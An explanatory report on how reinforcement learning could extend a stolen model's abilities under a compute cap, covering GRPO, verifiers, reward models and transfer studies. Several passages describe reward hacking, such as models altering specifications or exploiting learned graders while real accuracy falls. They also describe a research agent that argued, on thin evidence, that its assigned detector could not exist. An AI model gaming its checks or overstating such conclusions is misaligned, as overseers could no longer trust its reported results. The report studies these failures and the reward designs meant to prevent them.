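# Reinforcement learning without cheap automatic checks: how far it reaches in strategy, military planning, intelligence and biology

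## What a checkable answer does for training, and why it matters to a limit on computation

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later, as part of post-training, which is the name for all training after that first stage. The gains from reinforcement learning have been largest in mathematics and code, where a program can check each answer with very little computation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is the best-known example.

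Much of what a government would want from a model has no such check. No program can verify that a campaign plan, an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions or a proposal for a laboratory experiment is correct. Suppose a state has obtained a strong model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Suppose also that a treaty sets a compute cap, a limit on the computation the state may spend on training the model further, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The state wants the model to get better at military planning, intelligence analysis or biology than the base model, which is the model as copied. How much reinforcement learning could add depends on the size of the cap, but at least as much on what the state can find to score the model's answers.

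### The training loop

A developer guide from the chip maker NVIDIA lists seven parts of such a training run, but the basic process has four steps. The trainer gives the model a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt from the first word to the final answer, and may include many calls to software tools. A grader gives the attempt a numerical score. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to make the kind of output found in the better attempts more probable, and the process repeats with the updated model.

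Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. The model has to find one by trial and error, so reinforcement learning works best, according to NVIDIA, on tasks that a model can already do sometimes but not reliably. It also takes many attempts: NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super went through about 1.2 million rollouts, on 37 datasets with 21 different graders.

### One problem, eight attempts

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. An older method trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Shao and colleagues used 64 attempts per question, but eight is a common number and makes an easier example to follow.

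Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each score gives 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 for each correct attempt and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for each wrong one. The optimiser makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these values. The positive and negative values cancel (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25) because the method scores each attempt only relative to the other attempts at the same problem.

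GRPO as first published also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here about 0.43, which turns them into roughly +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that this division weights problems differently according to their difficulty, and many trainers now leave it out.

If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, each score minus the mean is 0, and the weights do not change. The same happens if all eight succeed, because the mean is 1 and every difference is again 0. The model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal, however much computation went into producing it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong scores, the strength of a GRPO update is exactly the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G for k correct attempts out of G. With eight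 attempts, the strength is highest at 0.5, when four are correct, and falls to 0.43 with two correct, 0.33 with one, and 0 with none.

These unanimous groups are common. From the solve rates recorded for 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a large mathematics collection, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The share would differ for a stronger or weaker model on the same problems, but the waste is large enough that *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until it has filled its batch with mixed ones. Hard problems are affected most. In the experiments of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the hardest class of problems contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, against 5.26 for easy ones, because hard problems seldom produced mixed groups. When they did, dividing by the standard deviation scaled their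 scores up more than it did for easy problems.

### What does the scoring

Nothing in this arithmetic depends on where the scores come from, and they can come from very different places.

A *verifier* is a program or procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or running code against a set of tests. Training on a verifier's scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier does not need to be able to do the task itself. In one of the training environments of *RLVE* (2025), a program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. To check the answer, the program only has to compare it with the original function.

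A *reward model* is a second model, trained on human judgments, that scores attempts no rule can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The trainer then fits a scoring function r so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A one-point lead means that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Only differences in score have meaning, so a reward model can rank two plans without indicating whether either would work.

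A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. For example, an answer might gain points for naming the main uncertainty and lose points for making a claim without a source. A rubric breaks one vague judgment into several narrower ones, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and decide whether an answer meets them.

NVIDIA uses "verifier" broadly enough to include reward models and language-model judges. This is convenient for a software toolkit, but it blurs the difference between checking a fact and predicting an opinion.

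All of these graders measure a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the result we want. For an arithmetic problem, the proxy is nearly the same as the result. Passing tests is a fairly good proxy for working software. Approval by a panel of officers is a much weaker proxy for a plan that would succeed against an enemy.

### Easy to check, and easy to repeat

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known argument for why the grader matters so much. Some tasks, like sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Others take about the same effort, like adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking means doing the sum again. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for a population would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training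 AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Wei's reason is that learning is faster when all five properties hold, because a trainer can make a great many updates, each carrying a lot of information. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Wei himself remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The law has held up well for tasks that are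 easy to check, but its implication that tasks without a check will lag needs evidence from such tasks.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), argues that checking is important but not enough. His example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications through the screen. It is easy to verify that an item was ordered or a tax return submitted, yet he observes that progress has been much slower than in code. He attributes this in good part to what he calls grindability, or replayability, which is whether a trainer can reset a task and run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. A trainer can give a thousand agents their own copies of a software repository, but can't send them all through the same Amazon checkout because Amazon would detect and block the bots. Developers can build imitation websites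 for practice, but at present that takes a lot of labour.

Slow progress in one field doesn't settle the matter, and Patel offers other explanations for it, including that models see little good visual material in their initial training. He also thinks models may soon master computer use, once they can write faithful copies of the applications on their own. His harder cases are ones that can't be copied, such as building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. Each attempt takes place in the world, and the result may take months or years to arrive. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one speech changed to find out which move affected the result. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had similarly argued the year before, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that a practice environment has to be resettable and efficient as well as rewardable.

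War and politics belong with Patel's hard cases. Patel leaves open whether training on millions of replayable tasks would still make a model good at them through transfer, which is improvement on tasks other than those it was trained on.

### Six properties of a grader

Together, these arguments imply that graders differ in six ways: how many resources a score takes to produce, how long it takes to arrive, how noisy it is, how fully it measures the real goal, how well it resists reward hacking, and how easily the task can be replayed.

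The time needed to grade each answer and the delay before it can be graded limit how many scores a trainer can get. If a human expert had spent ten minutes on each of Nemotron's 1.2 million rollouts, the grading would have taken 200,000 hours, or a hundred people working for a year. Instead, people grade a sample, and a reward model or a language model with a rubric grades the rest, which is faster but gives a looser proxy. The delay is harder to reduce, because a forecast about next year can't be scored until the outcome is known.

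Noise is error in the score. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a verifier can give a clean signal where people agree on the right output; where they don't, any reward built on their preferences inherits the disagreement, and no fixed pass-or-fail check can be right every time. Noise does more damage when the task is harder. If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, and the grader passes every good attempt but also 5% of bad ones, a hundred attempts will produce about one true success and five false ones, so about five-sixths of what the training reinforces is wrong. If the model succeeded on 50% of its attempts, only about one pass in twenty would be wrong. A state therefore needs a better grader to train a model on problems at the edge of the model's ability than to improve what the model already does well.

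Coverage and resistance to hacking are easy to confuse. Coverage is how much of the task the score measures. An accurate test of a plan's fuel arithmetic, for example, may not show whether the plan makes sense. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit such a gap, raising its score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure. Because the optimiser reinforces whatever scores well, a gap that honest users would never notice can come to dominate the model's behaviour. With a learned grader, the usual precaution, as Liu and colleagues explain, is to penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which also limits how much it can learn. Using a program as the grader doesn't remove the problem. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small training runs, mentions one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy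 fell. That failure was visible because accuracy was measured separately. For an intelligence assessment there may be no second measure, and a rising score would then look like success.

### What a limited amount of computation buys

A compute cap limits total arithmetic, and a rollout uses arithmetic whether or not the weights change afterwards. How much the state's model learns under the cap therefore depends on how often it succeeds. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, a group of eight attempts will all succeed or all fail, and so give no training signal, with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, by the formula in Bay and Yearick. A trainer that keeps sampling until it has at least one success and one failure needs 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

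| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance that a group of eight is silent | Average attempts until scores differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 25% | 10% | 4.3 |
| 5% | 66% | 20 |
| 1% | 92% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1,000 |

The first usable comparison takes more than twenty times as much compute on a task the model solves once in a hundred tries as on one it solves a quarter of the time. Theft therefore helps the state, because a strong stolen model starts further up the table than any model the state could have trained itself, and the same FLOP allowance yields more training.

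Partial credit is one way to give the model a training signal when every attempt fails. If the grader also rewards sound intermediate steps, eight failed attempts will rarely all get the same score, and the model can learn from the differences. NVIDIA recommends using partial credit sparingly, because too many intermediate rewards can teach a model to complete the rewarded steps instead of the task.

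A cap on training computation doesn't count the hours officers spend marking plans or the assays a laboratory runs. If such grading is the bottleneck, a state might run out of scores long before it reaches the cap, and lowering the cap somewhat would change little. But Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand, after which each check is trivial. A state with archives, staff officers and laboratories could put years of such work into building graders, none of it counted under the cap, and then use all its permitted computation on rollouts that those graders score in seconds.

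## Mathematics and code: what training on checkable answers added

In mathematics and programming, people had done much of the work of building graders before anyone trained language models with them. Competitions publish their answers, and programmers write tests alongside their code. In *Tülu 3*, a project of the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They used the usual procedure for training on human preferences but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of their 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half were instructions that set a condition a program could check.

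The gains were modest. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH collection. The largest, with 405 billion, improved more on MATH, from 59.9% to 67.3%. The models had already learned from worked examples and from pairs of better and worse answers. The runs were also short, with the 70-billion-weight model making about 400,000 attempts. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a run more than ten times as long that skipped those earlier stages.

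### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, describes two models, of which R1-Zero is the simpler experiment. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, showed it no worked solutions, and scored its attempts with two rules. One gave credit for a correct final answer or for code that passed its tests, and the other for placing the reasoning between set markers. They avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

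On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, the share of attempts with the right answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The attempts also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although neither rule rewarded length or reconsidering.

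The AIME problems were public before the base model's training data ended in July 2024. The team removed text that overlapped with test questions, but admits that it could have missed paraphrases. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on a set of Chinese olympiad problems from later that year is less likely to be affected by such overlap.

The run took about 101,000 hours of processor time, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000. That figure excludes the cost of the base model, which a state that had stolen the model's weights wouldn't have to pay either.

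They excluded mathematical proofs from the reinforcement learning because it was hard to determine whether a proof was correct, and they did little of it on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. The only biology was multiple-choice questions, which made up about 31% of a set of 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each. A model that guesses has between a one-in-eight and a one-in-four chance of earning full reward on each question.

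Writing and general conversation had no reliable check, and R1-Zero was poor at them. It won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model judges answers to everyday requests. The second model, R1, reached 87.6% after the team added supervised examples and reward models. But the team used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In their example, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

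### Where the two fields stand in late 2026

Models have since gone well beyond high-school competitions. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the news outlet QbitAI (2026). Epoch corrected the problem set between the two scores, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

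Proofs, which DeepSeek had left out, can now serve as training tasks if the model writes them in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold in 2025, according to Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

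*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to fix real faults in open-source projects and to prove properties of their code at the same time. The share of unseen faults the models fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

Headline scores can't show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, because developers also improved the base models and used more computation on each answer. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires comparing the same model before and after that training.

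### New ability, or old ability more often?

The usual measure for that comparison is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. Researchers estimate pass@k by sampling n attempts, counting the c that are correct and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

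Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, drawing up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

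They also checked which problems each model could solve. A base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those.

In their most informative experiment, they followed one 7-billion-weight model through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem. They tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

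| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find, but lost some of the rarer ones. Five other training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, gave a different result. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outscored its base model however many attempts each had.

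The table also suggests caution about this conclusion. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, which looks like memorisation. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Some of the lost breadth may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems, and training on more of them might avoid it. The run was also short, at about 460,000 attempts compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a larger run would overtake the base model. When they raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved a little, but the base model still scored higher.

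The opposing view is that training can gradually teach a model to solve problems that the base model would practically never solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this claim in its title. A curriculum is an ordering of tasks, typically from easy to hard. A model learns almost nothing from a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts, but practice on easier, related problems might raise its success rate enough for ordinary training to work.

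Whether that would count as a new ability depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain a correct solution given enough attempts, but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024, which is feasible for anyone to run. That is a fair reply for the problems they tested. But a solution that turns up once in a million attempts has no practical use, and training that made it routine would give users what is in practice a new ability.

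Newer evidence narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 prompts and tested it on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The trained versions beat the base model at every k up to 32. This is compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, who often saw the base model overtake the trained ones only at larger values of k.

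Ma and colleagues trained models that work in up to 20 turns and read a checker's error reports between attempts. Yue and colleagues had suggested a similar approach as a way past the base model's limits. On DafnyBench, a collection of programs with formal specifications, the share of unseen programming tasks that the models solved with a complete proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. That is a much larger gain than Yue and colleagues saw on new problems late in training, but a success rate alone doesn't show whether the untrained model would have found the same solutions in several hundred tries.

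Short runs seem mainly to make models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. It is plausible that long runs do more, but none of these experiments tests this by drawing hundreds of attempts from a model before and after training at R1-Zero's scale.

### What each side implies for stolen weights

If Yue and colleagues are right, the stolen model largely determines what the state can achieve, and further training makes the model dependable within those limits. That would still be valuable, and it might take little compute. In their 450-step run, about four-fifths of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. A compute cap would have to be very low to prevent such a gain.

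If the state can check answers when it uses a model, it may not need to train the model at all. The untrained model in the table solves 69% of new problems if someone can pick out a correct attempt from 256, while the trained model solves 28% on its first attempt. Generating those extra attempts isn't training, so it wouldn't count toward a cap on training computation. Nobody can confidently pick the best of 256 campaign plans, so for those the state would need a model whose first answer is good. Reliability is therefore most valuable in the fields where it is hardest to build the grader needed to train for it.

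Distillation can take a model past the limits of its base model, but it requires a stronger model to learn from. A state that has stolen the best model available has no stronger one to use, though a state that has stolen an older model might train it on answers collected from a better commercial model.

If the opposing view is right, the state could keep extending the stolen model's abilities for as long as it had computation and gradable problems. A cap would then restrict those abilities, which are more important than reliability. It would matter more how long the state could go on training, and whether it could build a series of easier problems leading up to the ones it cared about.

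### Answer keys and tests fail too

Even in mathematics, checking the final answer can miss mistakes in the reasoning. Yue and colleagues print a base model's solution to an AIME problem as an example of correct reasoning, chosen by hand from 2,048 attempts. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, and the final answer, 73, is right. A program that compares only final answers would mark this attempt correct, and training would reinforce the faulty arithmetic along with the rest.

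Answer keys can also be wrong, even when specialists write the problems specifically for a benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems in the collection.

Tests for code can accept a faulty program, because a test suite tries only some of the possible inputs. They can also reject a correct program if a test is itself wrong. DeepSeek's team tried to limit these errors for competition problems by having a model write candidate tests, discarding those that correct programs failed and keeping those that caught incorrect ones. The method depends on having programs already known to be right or wrong.

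Tests can also reject a correct program. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real faults in open-source software, and a model passes a task if its repair satisfies the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The technology site The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the remaining tasks, which models usually pass, but even if all of those are sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are defective.

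In training, a test that rejects every correct solution only wastes computation, but a test that accepts just one of several does more harm, because the model learns to produce whatever the test's author happened to expect.

Formal verification removes the problem of untested inputs. A developer specifies what the program must do, and a verifier checks a proof that it does so for every possible input. Tan used such a verifier to train models to write Dafny, a programming language built for verification. The share of attempts that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the rise came from weak specifications that the model could satisfy without solving the intended problem. After he removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

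Ma and colleagues designed their reward so that cheating never scores higher than an honest attempt. An honest but incomplete proof earns between 0 and 1, depending on how many of the required conditions it establishes, and a complete one earns between 2 and 3. A program that passes because the model altered the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove scores −2 or less. The partial credit also helped. The same training reached 93.5% on DafnyBench with this reward, but 71.0% with a plain pass-or-fail reward.

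These safeguards work only if the original specification is right, and people still have to write it. Tan mentions an advanced mathematics project in which a team of experts needed a month to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean before anyone began to prove it.

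## Does the gain carry over? Controlled tests of transfer

A state that can't score campaign plans could still train its stolen model on mathematics, where answer keys are easy to get, and hope that the model becomes a better planner. Released models provide little evidence on whether this would work, because their developers usually combine training on checkable answers with training on human preferences. Comparing a model trained on checkable answers with one trained on human preferences is also inconclusive, because the two will have been trained on different questions as well as graded differently, and either difference could explain the result.

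Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the questions from that of the grader. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a Chinese model with 4 billion weights and no post-training. Each reinforcement learning run used 5,000 prompts and the same optimiser, an older method than GRPO. A run made about 61,000 attempts, roughly a hundredth of R1-Zero's total, and took around three hours on eight processors.

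The prompts came from competition mathematics, from questions with known answers in many academic fields, or from ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. Grading used either a check against the known answer or a reward model, which scored the whole response without an answer key. The table compares the base model with two of the trained versions.

| Test | Base model | Mathematics prompts, answer check | Chat prompts, reward model |
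|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (harder requests) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

On the last two tests, a judge model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is the weighted share of comparisons won. Training on mathematics raised both scores substantially, achieving 45% of the reward model's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. Training on a larger number of checkable questions didn't close the remaining gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that another group trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many fields, scored only 30.3% and 65.0%.

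In the other direction, the model trained on chat requests did nearly as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics, even though only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from the human preferences it was trained on.

They also tried the reward model on the other prompts, which shows how much each ingredient contributed to the AlpacaEval 2 score.

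| Prompts | Answer check | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many fields | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Chat requests | no answer key | 61.2% |

Changing the grader on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points, while keeping the reward model and switching from mathematics to chat prompts added 27. A model can't learn much about open-ended work from a reward model if the prompts leave little room for good answers to differ. So a state with an excellent grader of military plans would also need realistic planning problems to train on, and probably many of them. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8% with 1,000 chat prompts to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000, although the larger sets also got more training steps. The MATH500 score had already reached 76.4% with 1,000.

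### How much was there to begin with

Some of the rise after mathematics training may have little to do with reasoning. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's answers hit the length limit, against 3.2% after training on mathematics. An unfinished answer will usually lose its comparison, so the model could gain many points just by learning to stop. For mathematics, Yin and colleagues showed that better formatting alone does not explain the gain. Badly formatted answers made up only 1.8% of the base model's attempts at MATH500, and the share with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after training. There is no similar breakdown of errors for the open-ended scores.

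A more informative test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already learned to follow instructions. Training it on mathematics raised AlpacaEval 2 from 20.8% to 23.3% and Arena-Hard from 26.0% to 27.2%. Training the same starting model on chat prompts with the reward model raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%, so it had plenty of room to improve. Mathematics training raised HumanEval by less than two points, compared with 24 for the Qwen model. The mathematics score rose by only 3.2 points, which left less gain to transfer, and one small model is weak evidence. Still, the state should expect the smaller transfer, because a stolen frontier model would resemble the Llama model more than Qwen3-4B-Base. Its developer would already have taught it to finish its answers and follow instructions.

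Further training on mathematics might make a chat model worse at chat. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained Qwen model this way, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, though its Arena-Hard score barely changed.

The judges are another weakness. On AlpacaEval 2, the first judge gave the chat-trained model 61.2% and the mathematics-trained model 29.9%, while a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave them 21.9% and 8.9%. The ranking stayed the same, but the second judge never scored the base model, so its scores support the claim that the reward model did better than mathematics but can't show whether mathematics helped at all. The reward model also had a built-in advantage, because it had learned to predict which answer people prefer and the tests use a judge to pick the preferable answer. Longer answers explain little of the chat-trained model's lead, which was still 77.0%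 to 62.8% on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

None of these tests comes close to a staff officer's or an analyst's work, since each consists of a single question and a single answer. The closest to a test of expertise is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, on which the base model and the mathematics-trained model both scored 43.4%. The chat-trained model scored 49.0%, but that gain could be mostly luck, because two runs of another configuration that differed only in their random seed scored 4 points apart. A repeat with an 8-billion-weight model showed the same pattern on the open-ended tests, which is limited evidence that the pattern holds across model sizes.

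### Practising mathematics and copying it

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied how far the gains from training only on mathematics carry over to other tasks. They first evaluated more than 20 released reasoning models. Those trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their non-mathematical abilities, while those trained on written solutions often lost some. Because the models also differed in size, data and design, the team then ran a controlled test on Qwen3-14B-Base with about 47,000 mathematics examples.

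One copy of the model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and another was trained by distillation, imitating a stronger model's correct solutions.

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
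| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The two methods did about equally well on mathematics, but imitation lowered the model's instruction-following score by 27 points. Reinforcement learning works on outputs the model already produces, so it tends to change the model's other behavior less. Huan and colleagues measured this change as KL divergence, which is zero when training leaves the model's word-by-word probabilities unchanged. On the instruction-following test it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after a second imitation run, whose example solutions lacked extended reasoning. Imitation also did damage in Yin and colleagues' Qwen experiments with 5,000 prompts, where training on worked mathematics solutions lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 43.4%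 to 10.1%. A state that planned to improve an older stolen model by distilling a newer commercial one would have to check for this kind of damage with tests outside mathematics.

Training on mathematics alone was followed by a sixfold rise in the planning score on ACPBench, the row most likely to interest a military planner. Better mathematical reasoning probably did not cause the rise. The second imitation run improved just as much on the same planning test, reaching 69.3%, although its average across four mathematics tests rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%. The cause was likely something simpler, such as learning to give answers in the form the test expects.

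The same row distorts the summary measure. Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index as the average relative gain on a group of other tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, multiplied by 100. A relative gain is the rise divided by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. They report an index of about 80 for reinforcement learning on the other reasoning tests. Without ACPBench, the index calculated from the printed scores is about 15.

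That leaves gains of 15 points on graduate science, 11 on programming and under 3 on medicine. The science gain conflicts with the smaller Qwen model's flat GPQA-Diamond score, though the larger model and much larger training set may explain the difference. The small medical gain is less surprising, because practice at algebra may help a model work through a problem more carefully but can't supply facts about diseases that the model never learned.

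### Six days on an open research question

Short tests on small models can't show how frontier systems behave when a project lasts days and nobody has defined success in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined this using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to.

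An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for its running costs, rented processors and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors graded the result as reviewers, and they were hard to fool because they had spent months on the same question.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering went well. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete manuscripts. The only technical fault that people had to fix was a bug in the software connecting the model to its tools. This surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

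The agents' first ideas were also good, and both sets of authors recognised hypotheses close to their own early ones. But the agents responded badly when an experiment failed. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried and discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to design could not exist. Its evidence was a handful of failed attempts, mostly on artificially altered data. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent.

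Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer, another language model that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer able to judge research reliably could serve as a grader for reinforcement learning. They can't say whether their reviewer is reliable, because both papers were poor. It may have recognised poor work, or it may simply reject everything, in which case its uniformly low scores would give no training signal. Testing this would require a set of good and bad papers on comparable questions, with experts' verdicts on each.

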